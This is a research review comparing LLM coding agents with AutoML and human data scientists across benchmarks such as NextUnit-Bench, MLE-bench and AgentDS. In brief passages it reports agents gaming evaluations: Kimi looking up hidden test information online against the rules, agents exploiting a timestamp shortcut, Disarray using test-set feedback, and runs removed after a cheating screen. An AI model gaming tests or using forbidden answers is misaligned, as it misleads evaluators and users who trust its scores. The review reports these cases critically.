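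The most likely explanation is that AIDE made up for weaknesses in the models of 2024. Jiang and colleagues report that general-purpose agents tended to stop early or struggled to refine their work, and that long histories overfilled the prompt. A model that keeps working, fixes its own errors and keeps track of its best version has less use for a program that does these things for it, so the program is often just a simple loop. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents on long tasks, describes two such loops. Linear repeatedly prompts the agent to refine its latest version and returns the last one. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best validation score. *SpecBench* also runs AIDE's tree search with a full coding agent making the changes at each node, so tree search and coding agents can be combined.

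Convenience also matters, particularly for non-experts. When Fang and colleagues compared agents in 2025, only MLZero and the command-line version of Codex turned raw files into predictions without human help. The researchers had to run DS-Agent's code by hand and retrieve AIDE's results from its working folders.

Evidence that plain agents also build better models is more limited. The nearest comparison comes from PostTrainBench, where the agent must further train a small language model on tasks such as mathematics and coding. In Chen and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code averages 41.8, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 36.2, and Pro² Agent 30.7. However, Pro² Agent ran on weaker Gemini models, and one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 22.0 in OpenCode, a plain command-line agent. The comparison is rough because the plain agents had 10 hours on a newer graphics processor and Pro²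 Agent had 24 hours on an older one. The results suggest that a stronger model can make up for a missing scaffold, and that a weaker model still gains from having one.

With the model held constant, the scaffold clearly helped. On the easier MLE-bench competitions, Pro² Agent won medals in 89.4% of cases, against 56.1% for a version that tracked only its code and scores. Pro² Agent's developers built that simpler version themselves rather than using a plain agent such as Claude Code or Codex, and their table for the full benchmark includes only purpose-built systems. People seem to be dropping scaffolds because strong models do well enough without them, but none of these comparisons shows that scaffolds have stopped helping.

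### The direct predictor

The last arrangement uses no pipeline. The manager pastes past appointments into a chat with the language model, adds tomorrow's list and asks who will miss their appointments.

Hollmann and colleagues describe an early version by Hegselmann and colleagues (2023), which wrote out each row of a table as text and had a language model fill in the column to be predicted. It did best on datasets of up to eight examples but did worse than other methods on larger ones. The computation also grew with the square of the number of cells in the table, so the clinic's 4,000 development rows, which hold 500 times as many cells as eight rows, would need 250,000 times the computation. Hollmann and colleagues add that such predictions are hard to interpret and may be inconsistent. CAAFE therefore has the language model write code instead of reading the table, so that one request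 produces a program that handles every row.

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN also make predictions from a table's rows without further training, but they were trained on tables rather than text. They are much closer to an AutoML tool than to a chatbot, and the user still has to supply a clean table and a target column.

Asking a language model directly would suit a clinic in its first week, with only eight appointments on record, too few to train a model. A clinic with 5,000 appointments could do the same, but the manager would get a list of names with no program to inspect and no validation score. To measure the list's accuracy, she would have to hold back some past appointments, hide their outcomes and the follow-up column from the model, and count its mistakes.

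## Do language model agents build better models than AutoML?

Agents beat AutoML by a wide margin on raw recordings, where someone must first work out what to measure. The results are much closer on tables that are already cleaned. When the language model makes the predictions itself, AutoML usually wins.

### Predicting for machines the model has never seen

The clearest win for agents comes from NextUnit-Bench, a benchmark built from 24 public datasets of machine records and introduced in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026). Its industrial maintenance tasks include recognising a damaged bearing, estimating how many cycles a jet engine has left, and warning that a hard disk will fail within a week.

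The researchers split most datasets by physical machine, so an agent develops its model on some bearings and must then make predictions for a bearing that is not in its data. Three datasets have no independent machines, so the researchers held out whole operating conditions instead. Most datasets have several such splits, or folds, which makes 58 modelling tasks in all.

For each task, the agent received a description, the labelled records from the development machines and a Python environment, but not the name of the dataset. It had two hours, including reasoning time, to deliver a program that makes predictions. An evaluator then ran the program on the records from the hidden machines, and the agent never saw the result.

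Errors in micrometres of wear and errors in engine cycles cannot be averaged directly, so the benchmark measures each method against a fixed baseline:

$$S = 100 \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{E}{B}\right)$$

E is the method's error on the hidden machines. B is the average error of two untuned models, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and a small neural network. Suppose the baseline's estimates of the wear on a milling cutter are off by 20 micrometres on average and those of an agent's program are off by 12. Then S = 100 × (1 − 12/20) = 40, meaning the agent removed 40% of the baseline's error. A program that was off by 30 micrometres on average would score 0, the same as one that crashed.

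| Method | Average S | Runs that delivered nothing usable | Runs worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| AutoGluon or FLAML, with generic signal features | 18.7 | | |
| Gemma 4 (small, local) | 16.5 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (small, local) | 14.3 | 29.3% | 27.6% |
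| FLAML | 13.5 | | |
| AutoGluon | 11.6 | | |

FLAML is Microsoft's AutoML tool. The first four rows show frontier agents, whose models are too large for a factory's own hardware. Even the weakest scored well above the best AutoML result. When the researchers repeated whole sets of runs, no frontier agent's average changed by more than 1.2 points.

The average overstates the agents' performance, though, because S never falls below zero. If scores can fall to −100, Astra's average drops from 43.0 to 33.8, Kimi takes the lead with 37.7, and Luna falls to 17.5. Astra delivered a program worse than two untuned models in 5 of its 58 runs, and Luna did so in 12. Someone who commissions a single model cares about the risk of such a result at least as much as about the average.

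### Is the benchmark fair to AutoML?

AutoML tools for tabular data expect one row per case, so someone must first turn a vibration recording, which is a long string of numbers, into columns. In NextUnit-Bench, the AutoML systems received the same inputs as the fixed baseline, with long recordings thinned out and the number of training rows capped, while the agents could read the original files. AutoGluon and FLAML therefore started with less information than the agents.

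Chen, Zeng and Barros computed a set of generic signal features, which raised both tools' scores to 18.7. On seven signal datasets, a larger automatic feature library, tsfresh, raised FLAML's score to 28, but Astra scored 57 on the same folds. Generic features were enough for easy problems, raising AutoML from 0 to above 90 on one widely used bearing dataset. On four harder datasets, AutoML stayed below 15, while Astra scored between 21 and 100.

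The scoring rules lower AutoML's scores only slightly. A failed fit scores zero, and counting it as a constant prediction instead adds one or two points. The researchers did not run AutoML on one dataset of machine sounds and scored it zero there, but excluding that dataset raises AutoML with features only to 19.5, against 43.6 for Astra. They also rescored everything with AutoGluon plus features as the baseline B, and Astra still removed 37% of that baseline's error. If anything, AutoML had an advantage on time, because nearly every AutoGluon fit overran its two-hour target and the researchers accepted the late results.

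A more serious objection is that nobody used the AutoML tools well. A good engineer would have designed features for each kind of machine. And unless the researchers replaced AutoGluon's random split with one that grouped the rows by machine, it was choosing models by how well they performed on bearings already in the training data. NextUnit-Bench therefore does not show whether agents beat AutoML used by an expert. It compares an agent with AutoML used by someone who adds no judgement of their own, which is the right comparison for the clinic manager because she would not design signal features either.

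### Where the advantage comes from

Agents might outperform AutoML because they write better code or because they make better modelling decisions. To separate these explanations, Chen, Zeng and Barros had Astra describe each finished model in a plan of about 500 English words. The plan included every choice the agent had made, down to the hyperparameters, but no code or fitted numbers. A second agent then built the model from the plan. In a further test, each agent wrote its plans from the task description and the layout of the files, without seeing any data.

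| Who wrote the plan | Luna builds the model | Astra builds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, after working on the data | 36.8 | 44.2 (its own run, no plan) |
| Luna, after working on the data | 31.0 (its own run, no plan) | 31.5 |
| Astra, without the data | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna, without the data | 26.0 | 28.0 |

When Astra followed Luna's plans, its performance dropped to Luna's level. On 16 of the 44 folds where the comparison is informative, its predictions were identical to Luna's, although the two programs shared only 1–3% of their lines. Better coding evidently added very little once the decisions were fixed. Luna closed nearly half of its gap to Astra by following Astra's plans.

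The plans the two agents wrote before seeing the data scored almost the same, so Astra's lead comes mainly from trying things on the data and learning from the results. However, both models come from OpenAI and may share much of their training, so the initial plans of two unrelated models might differ more. Even the plans written without seeing the data scored 26 to 30, above AutoML with generic features. A language model's general knowledge of how bearings or engines fail seems to help more here than an automated search without that knowledge.

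The winning designs were fairly simple, and only 6 of Astra's 58 used a neural network. The researchers then had Astra simplify its plans by dropping neural networks, merging ensembles into single models and using only standard packages, and the simplified designs still scored 42.6. Seven extra toolkits, including an Amazon guide to predictive maintenance, lowered the agents' scores by 0.7 points on average.

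Published methods are another kind of ready-made plan. Astra read 20 papers on four of the datasets and programmed their methods for the benchmark's folds. Only 6 of the 30 resulting models beat Astra's own design, though the best of them beat it on two of the four datasets. Another language model judged all 30 faithful to the papers. But Astra programmed the models it was competing against, and when it followed the papers' original test procedures, it reproduced the reported numbers in only 8 of 14 attempts, so some of the methods may be better than they looked.

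Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure success. Papers on jet engines usually count any engine with more than 125 cycles left as having exactly 125. Under that convention, three of the four methods that Astra rebuilt had errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles, close to their published errors. All four had errors of 31 to 37 cycles when predicting the true remaining life of the same engines. Someone who picks a method for its published accuracy may therefore get a much worse model than expected.

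### Models that run on the user's own computer

A clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside server would need a language model that runs on its own hardware. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 are small enough to run this way, and they did no better than AutoML on NextUnit-Bench. Gemma produced a program in 56 of 58 runs, but the programs were weak. Qwen produced nothing in 17 runs, almost always because it ran out of time.

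Good instructions from Astra made Qwen less likely to deliver a working program. It did so in 32% of runs with Astra's plans, compared with 57% when it worked alone, because it got lost in code it could not finish. When it finished, the result was about as good as what it built on its own. Chen, Zeng and Barros read 100 of its failed runs. In half, Qwen was making progress but too slowly, often because one training command used up most of the two-hour limit. A third were stuck in loops, usually because Qwen never worked out how the evaluator would call its program. Raising the limit to four hours cut the failures from 23 to 12 but did not change the average score.

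### Shortcuts and remembered datasets

Some of the agents' points came from flaws in the data. In one dataset, on a building's air-handling units, the people who collected the data had introduced faults into every unit on the same schedule, so the date and time of day predict the faults. Most frontier agents found and used this pattern. When the researchers shifted each hidden unit's clock by a random amount and reran the same programs, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. Two other datasets, on oil wells and wind turbines, contain subtler clues of the same kind, such as the length of a recording.

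The clinic's follow-up column works the same way. Testing on hidden machines did not expose the pattern because those machines shared the schedule. The agents broke no rule, and a person who knew only the data might have done the same. Only someone who knows how the data was produced can see that the timestamp is useless in a real building. Without the three datasets, the ranking stays the same, with Astra at 40.4 and Luna at 29.2.

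The agents may also have remembered the datasets, which are all public. Astra correctly named 22 of the 24 from the task documentation, and Luna and DeepSeek named 18 each. Chen, Zeng and Barros checked whether recognizing a dataset improved the results. Astra's lead over AutoML with features was 24 points on five little-known datasets free of shortcuts, and 23 on the well-known ones. For the two agents whose reasoning they could read, runs that mentioned the dataset's name did not score detectably higher than the others.

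The agents could also use the internet, but not to look up answers. A search of their commands found one violation. Kimi looked up how long a hidden bearing test had lasted and wrote a wrong value into its program, which lowered its score. The researchers say they cannot entirely rule out memorisation. But a model that only reproduced the literature would presumably have scored close to the published methods, and Astra's designs mostly beat them.

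### On clean tables the margin nearly disappears

*Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) presents LACE, a system designed to keep the language model from recognizing the dataset. LACE gives the model only the type of task, the approximate number of rows and the number of columns of each kind. It withholds the column names and the metric. The model writes pipelines, receives a validation score or an error message for each, and rewrites the better ones until it has produced 100 candidates.

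Over 68 classification tasks, LACE with GPT-5.4-mini won 33 comparisons with AutoGluon and lost 35, and the typical difference in score was negligible. It clearly beat two other AutoML systems, H2O and auto-sklearn. LACE and the AutoML systems had the same running time. The language model could not use its knowledge of the subject, and AutoGluon had to run without its neural networks, so the comparison tested search alone. On that, a small language model was about as good as the best AutoML tool.

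Giving an agent more freedom does not necessarily lead to better models. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent gets noisy results when it searches over features, models and hyperparameters at the same time. Chance differences between training runs often hide the small gain from a useful new column, and the agent fits the validation data too closely.

Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, had an agent revise a neural network for 50 rounds on each of four datasets, using Karpathy's Autoresearch loop. The result was 0.1% worse than that of ordinary hyperparameter tuning. The agent kept returning to a few familiar techniques, tested one change at a time, and was worse than a conventional optimiser at choosing numerical settings such as the learning rate.

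The researchers then had Claude Code write dozens of alternative parts for each type of model, such as new ways to prepare numerical columns, without seeing any dataset. A conventional optimiser picked the best combination for each table. Across 45 datasets, this improved single models by 0.5% to 0.8% on average, but AutoGluon's full ensemble still outperformed all of them, including ensembles of a single model type. The test procedure of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables, gives single model types more of the averaging that AutoGluon does internally. On that benchmark, two of the agent-designed ensembles beat an AutoGluon ensemble of conventional models.

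Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone. When Sergazinov and colleagues added some of the agent-designed models to AutoGluon's list, AutoGluon used them in its final ensemble on 43 of the 45 datasets and gave them 54% of the weight on average.

### Fraud detection and the value of a second attempt

The best result for an agent on ready-made tables comes from fraud detection. *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of building a fraud detector on five datasets. In the paper's own system, also called SAGE, one agent summarises the dataset, a second chooses an algorithm and writes a program, and a third revises that program for up to 20 rounds. The user supplies only the data and the name of the column to predict. The other five methods were AutoGluon, FLAML, random search, three human fraud analysts, and Claude Opus 4.7 writing one complete program from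 a description of the data with no chance to revise it.

SAGE had the best average rank across all datasets and four metrics, at 1.30 out of 6, followed by the analysts (2.25), AutoGluon (3.05), FLAML (4.00), random search (5.05) and the one-shot program (5.35). The difference between SAGE and the analysts was not statistically significant.

The one-shot program is closest to what many people do when they ask a chatbot for code and run it unchanged. On a table of online purchases with 433 columns, it scored 0.33 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. AutoGluon scored 0.61, the analysts 0.777 and SAGE 0.782. Without its revision rounds, SAGE scored 0.50, so most of its gain over the one-shot program on this table came from running the code, looking at the result and trying again.

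SAGE's lead over AutoML is less solid than the ranks suggest. On three of the five datasets, its F1 was only about 0.01 above AutoGluon's. Much of its average advantage comes from PaySim, a simulated log of mobile payments, where SAGE scored 0.997 and AutoGluon 0.80. That score may only show that SAGE learned the simulator's rules. Random search scored just 0.16 on PaySim, even though it started from the algorithm, data preparation and features that SAGE had chosen, which suggests that it was badly configured. The test rows were also a random sample, whereas a real fraud detector has to catch fraud that occurs after it was trained.

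### When the language model makes the predictions itself

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026) adds preparation steps to the direct prediction described in the previous section. Four GPT-4o agents handle each case in turn, and none of them writes a pipeline. One describes the columns, one suggests useful combinations of them, one retrieves similar past cases, and the last predicts the outcome.

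The researchers compared these agents with three AutoML tools, AutoGluon, H2O and MLJAR, on eleven yes-or-no tasks. The agents matched or beat AutoML on the five tasks that used well-known datasets, which were probably in GPT-4o's training data. The other six tasks were meant to be new to the model, and AutoML won five of them, by margins that ranged from small to large.

| Dataset | AutoGluon, ROC AUC | GPT-4o agents, ROC AUC |
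|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 0.997 | 0.809 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.915 | 0.731 |
| Student depression | 0.912 | 0.842 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.946 | 0.912 |
| Rental prices | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Effect of AI tools on grades | 0.485 | 0.500 |

On the last dataset, no method did better than guessing. The agents also strongly favoured one answer. In the postpartum data, they correctly identified 98.6% of the women at risk but only 31.9% of those who were not. If the clinic used a model like that to decide whom to phone, the receptionist would call most of the patients who were going to come anyway.

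Sanatizadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's good results on old datasets came from memory. The evidence fits, but some of the new datasets may not be new enough to test this. They describe all six as released after September 2024, yet date the two depression datasets to 2023 in their reference list. If GPT-4o had seen those two, its losses on them make it look like an even weaker predictor and weaken the case for memorisation.

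The study is not evidence against agents in general, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and never built or tuned a model in it. Sanatizadeh and colleagues also found that XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, predicted better than the agents, though the language model was somewhat useful for suggesting which columns mattered. They recommend using language models to direct conventional tools that make the predictions, which is roughly what the agents in NextUnit-Bench did.

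### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | What the language model did | Time for AutoML | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zeng and Barros | Raw machine recordings | Explored the data and wrote the pipeline | Two hours, usually exceeded | Agents far ahead |
| Chen, Liang and colleagues | Five fraud tables | Wrote a pipeline and revised it | FLAML had about as long as SAGE | Agent ahead, often narrowly |
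| Kitharidis and colleagues | 68 tables without column names | Wrote pipelines without seeing the data | Same as the agent | Level |
| Sergazinov and colleagues | 45 tables | Wrote new parts for single models | Four hours | AutoGluon's ensemble ahead |
| Sanatizadeh and colleagues | Six small tables meant to be new | Predicted each row | One hour | AutoML ahead on five |

The form of the data explains most of the pattern. AutoML searches for the best way to predict from a table, which is nearly all the work when the table is clean. After twenty years of research on that search, there is little left for an agent to improve. When the table does not exist yet, the largest gains come from deciding what its columns should be, which AutoML hardly attempts.

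Column names matter too, because a language model can read them and AutoML cannot. In an example from Fu and colleagues, agents working with a dataset on aircraft wing noise used the headings for frequency, air speed and wing thickness to work out standard formulas from aeroacoustics. They added these as columns, which cut their model's error from 1.073 to 0.888. LACE hides the headings, so agents cannot make gains of this kind on it.

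Such knowledge helps most when there are few rows. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, had a language model score each column's likely relevance, then used validation data to determine how much to rely on the scores. The scores reduced errors by about 26% on a genetic dataset with 189 patients and 1,000 columns, but by only 1.4% on bank marketing data with 1,000 customers and 16 columns. The clinic has 5,000 appointments and a handful of columns, so it would probably gain little from a language model's guesses about which ones matter. It has more to gain from a well-chosen new column, such as a patient's earlier missed visits.

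Time budgets seem to explain less of the difference. Astra's runs on NextUnit-Bench took 32 minutes of active time on average, while AutoGluon usually ran for more than two hours and still did worse. On clean tables, the version of the AutoML tool also matters. TabArena rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000. On its classification tables, Fu and colleagues give AutoGluon 1.3 a rating of 1473 and AutoGluon 1.5, at its "extreme" setting, 1665, both after four hours.

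### Prediction without any tuning

Tabular foundation models also compete with AutoML, but they do not use a language model. They replace the search for a model with a single pass over the table.

The best-known family of tabular foundation models is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of 1,000 rows for the first version and a million for the current one, TabPFN-3. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that a single pass beats tuned models and ensembles of them on TabArena, and that a slower version, sold as a service, beats AutoGluon 1.5 in about a tenth of AutoGluon's running time. Google released a rival, TabFM, in June 2026. Kong and Das (2026) explain in *Introducing TabFM* that it was trained on hundreds of millions of artificial tables and that users of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse,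 can call it with a short database query.

In Fu and colleagues' ranking on TabArena, TabFM scores 1785 and AutoGluon 1.5, run for four hours, scores 1668, while TabPFN-3 is roughly level with AutoGluon. The order of TabFM and TabPFN-3 is uncertain because Google, which produced this ranking, and Grinsztajn and colleagues were each testing their own product. The LACE study, which is independent of both, also found TabPFN-3 and TabICL, an open model of the same kind, more accurate than its own pipelines, though typically by only about 0.3 percentage points. TabPFN-3 could not handle six of the 68 tasks.

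These models need clean tables, so they would not have solved the NextUnit-Bench tasks by themselves. Two time-series foundation models, the nearest equivalents for sensor recordings, scored 12.5 and 11.2 on that benchmark after further training on each fold. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* page describes a licence for research and internal evaluation, so a clinic would probably have to pay to use the model every day.

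Later work by some of the same Google researchers suggests that complex feature engineering still helps TabFM, although Kong and Das write that the model also makes it unnecessary. In TabFM-Auto, a coding agent leaves TabFM unchanged and rewrites only the steps around it, such as cleaning the data, adding columns and choosing which past cases to show the model. This raised the score from 1785 to 2013, and one version beat AutoGluon 1.5 on 91% of the test splits. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the agent developed each pipeline on the first split's training data, which includes rows that later splits use for testing. Still, the 228-point gain suggests that much of the useful information about a table isn't in its numbers.

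For the clinic, a tabular foundation model would make AutoML's main job nearly instant, but the manager's work would stay the same. TabFM ignores column names, so it would treat "follow-up call" as just another column, though a very informative one. An agent using TabFM would at least read the column's name.

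## How do agents compare with skilled human modellers?

The best agents now do well enough to earn a medal in about three-quarters of past Kaggle competitions. In the one large contest built around knowledge of particular industries, they finished well behind the best human teams, but the agents had only ten minutes per task.

### How MLE-bench awards a medal

Most claims that agents match human data scientists rest on a single benchmark. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into offline tests for agents. The researchers began with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those run by community members, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The tasks range from deciphering ancient scrolls to predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. The researchers sorted the tasks by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting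 training time. The low tier (22 competitions) takes under two hours, the medium tier (38) two to ten hours, and the high tier (15) more than ten.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases the researchers built a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and checked that the competition's sample submission scored about the same on both test sets. An agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can check that the file's format is valid, but it doesn't see a score. The grader then places the result on the final human leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules.

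| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entrants |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entrants |

The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. A bronze can mean beating 60% of competitors in a small competition or 90% in a large one, so a medal does not always indicate expert skill. Winning medals in many competitions is harder for people. Only nine have ever done so in 75 different competitions, and it took them years.

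### From 17% to 76%

When MLE-bench launched in October 2024, the best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. About one in six of its attempts did not produce a valid file. The project's public page, OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, tracks later results, and two later papers add to them. Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent, the system that keeps a list of suspected problems, on all 75 competitions. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, compared PRAXIST, in which groups of agents work in parallel and pass their findings to the next group, with Claude Code, a general coding agent.

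| System and main language model | Date | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 81.8% | 76.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
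| PRAXIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 90.9% | 81.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 24 hours | November 2026 | 89.4% | | | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 48 hours | November 2026 | | | | 76.0% |

Pro² Agent's low-tier figure comes from three runs on those 22 competitions, and Chen and colleagues give no results for the other two tiers. The agent won 57 medals with 48 hours, four more than with 24, and three of those four were bronze. It beat the median human entrant in 84% of competitions with either time limit, so the extra day helped mainly where it was already competitive.

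Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 73.3% with a strong model, slightly better than Pro² Agent in 24 hours with a weaker one. This result is relevant to whether agents still need a scaffold, but the conditions differed. Claude Code could run up to eight experiments at once per task and had 36 hours for five of the tasks.

PRAXIST has the highest figure, but it answers a different question. For each competition, Li and colleagues report the attempt with the best official grade among those that passed their integrity review. A Kaggle entrant has to choose a final submission before the final scores are out. Choosing afterwards can make a large difference, which Chan and colleagues measured by estimating the chance of at least one medal in k attempts:

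$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here n is the number of runs on a competition, c is the number that won a medal, and the average is over competitions. If an agent wins a medal in 4 of 16 runs, its chance of a medal is 25% with one attempt and 96% with eight. Over the whole benchmark, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

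PRAXIST's 80.0% therefore measures how often it produced any medal-winning model, which is more generous than measuring how often it would have submitted one. Li and colleagues do not compare their results with the public leaderboard because its entries follow different conventions. The clinic manager would have no official grader to pick the best of her agent's attempts.

### Old competitions with public solutions

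Kaggle winners often publish their methods, and language models learn from the public web, so an agent may recall a solution instead of finding one. Chan and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments, when GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset.

MLE-bench tested in three ways whether agents' medals depended on prior familiarity with the competitions. The first test measured how well GPT-4o's base model could predict the text of each competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts, assuming that familiar text is easier to predict. This measure of familiarity did not correlate with performance. The second test rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. The third compared the code behind each medal with popular public notebooks for the same competition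 and found no plagiarism.

These checks are good evidence about GPT-4o but weak evidence about its successors. GPT-4o wins medals in under 9% of competitions, so it may be unable to use a winning solution even if it remembers one. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that an agent can also search the web during a run and find the winning write-ups for the competition it is attempting. Blocking the competition by name is not enough, because entries to a later edition may reuse the winning code.

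Their own benchmark avoids this by restricting what an agent may learn from. They held out 12 competitions and drew lessons only from 148 others that the held-out ones could not have influenced. With these lessons, the agent's average score, scaled to be comparable across competitions, more than doubled, and the gain was statistically significant on 11 of the 12 tasks. This partly answers the objection, since an agent can improve a great deal by learning from other people's past solutions, as experienced Kaggle competitors do, without seeing the answer to its own task.

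The age of the competitions favours agents in another way. Two of the low-tier tasks, on bird and whale calls, date from 2013, and an agent can use methods that didn't exist then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and set the difficulty tiers for an engineer working today. But the medal thresholds still reflect what people achieved at the time, so a medal doesn't show that an agent would beat a skilled person using current tools.

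The system Disarray reached 77.8% in February 2026, but OpenAI marks that result as having known leakage. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), a request to join the leaderboard, notes that Disarray was disqualified for using feedback from the test set and that submissions have been on hold since April 24, 2026. Orze's own results show how much a single task can affect a score on the low tier. Its list of 22 competitions leaves out one in which it had won no medal because of a grading fault, and includes a practice competition from outside the tier, in which it won gold.

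OpenAI also lists four competitions whose files give away some or all of the answers. In one, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and a column names the giver, if known. This column leaks the answer, as the clinic's follow-up calls did, and the screening missed it even though machine learning engineers assembled the benchmark by hand. In another competition, on recognising spoken words, the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, as the clinic's patients would after a random split. The four competitions could account for up to 5.3 percentage points of the medal rate, as much as Pro² Agent gained from its second day.

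### Medal counts can reverse a ranking

A medal rate reflects only whether scores reach a medal threshold. In a contest on detecting eye disease, a rival of Pro² Agent was stuck for several hours at 0.9194, just short of the silver threshold of 0.9196. That difference is too small to matter to patients, but it decides whether the agent wins silver. An agent that moves up from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle does not raise its medal rate.

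In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the average leaderboard percentile, arguing that medal thresholds "amplify noise and hide progress on hard tasks". They train a small language model to predict a modelling program's output, including its errors and validation score, so that an agent can compare several programs and run only the most promising. The best version of this search also skipped many runs whose outcome the model predicted with confidence. On 17 low-tier competitions, it raised an AIDE agent from the 45th percentile to the 55th. A medal count would have captured only the improvements that crossed a bronze threshold.

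PRAXIST's results show how far the two kinds of measure can disagree. It won 60 medals, 49 of them gold, while Claude Code won 55, 34 of them gold. But on the 70 competitions where both have a score, Claude Code scored better on 36 and PRAXIST on 33, with one tie. The other five competitions count as failures for Claude Code because it has no accepted score on them after a screen for cheating.

Rankings also depend on whether all medals count or only golds. Pro² Agent's 48-hour run won medals in 76.0% of competitions, compared with 65.3% for MLEvolve's latest version, but it won gold in only 25.3%, compared with MLEvolve's 34.7%. Someone would therefore choose MLEvolve over Pro² Agent if they cared more about getting the best possible model on a few tasks than a decent model on most.

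Scores vary by chance between runs, by about 2 points for MLEvolve and about 4 for ML-Master 2.0, judging from the standard errors on OpenAI's page. Pro² Agent had only one run at each time limit, so its 5.3-point gain from the second day could be partly due to chance. The systems also differ in hardware, time and language model, and Chen and colleagues describe their table of rival systems as context, not a controlled comparison.

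Percentiles can also mislead. OpenAI warns that in three low-tier competitions the top score and the median are almost the same. In those competitions, a tiny improvement moves an agent past hundreds of people, whichever measure is used. The overall trend still holds, because the rise from 17% to more than 70% is far larger than any of these effects. But a gap of a few points between two current systems is weak evidence about which one the clinic should use.

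### When the task needs knowledge of the business

The most important limit of MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that its competitions come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and a clear metric. In real research, working these out is part of the problem.

AgentDS comes closer to ordinary work by testing whether a modeller can use knowledge of an industry. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 challenges in commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. Each has a main table and additional files, such as clinical notes, photographs or PDFs. The data are synthetic, and the researchers put some of the information that determines the outcome in the additional files instead of the table. They checked that a standard model trained on the table alone did worse than one that used everything.

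In October 2025, 29 teams totalling 80 people competed for ten days and could use any AI tools. The researchers later entered AI systems that worked alone. Some language models received one prompt per challenge and wrote one program. Three agent tools, all using Claude Opus 4.7, could run their code and revise it for up to ten minutes.

For each challenge, an entrant ranked r out of n scored (n + 1 − r)/n, so third place out of ten earned 0.8. Skipping a challenge earned zero. The overall score is the average of the six industry scores, each of which is the average of the challenge scores in that industry.

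| Entrant | Overall score | Rank among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best human team, with AI tools | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one prompt | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | 0.156 | |

The median team's very low score probably reflects skipped challenges more than poor models, so beating it means little. The gap to the best team is more informative, but it reflects more than modelling skill. The team had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, while the agents had ten minutes. Pro² Agent takes a day or two on a single competition, so AgentDS doesn't show what an agent could do with a comparable amount of time. The researchers also designed the data to defeat generic methods, so the failure of those methods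 is partly a result of the design.

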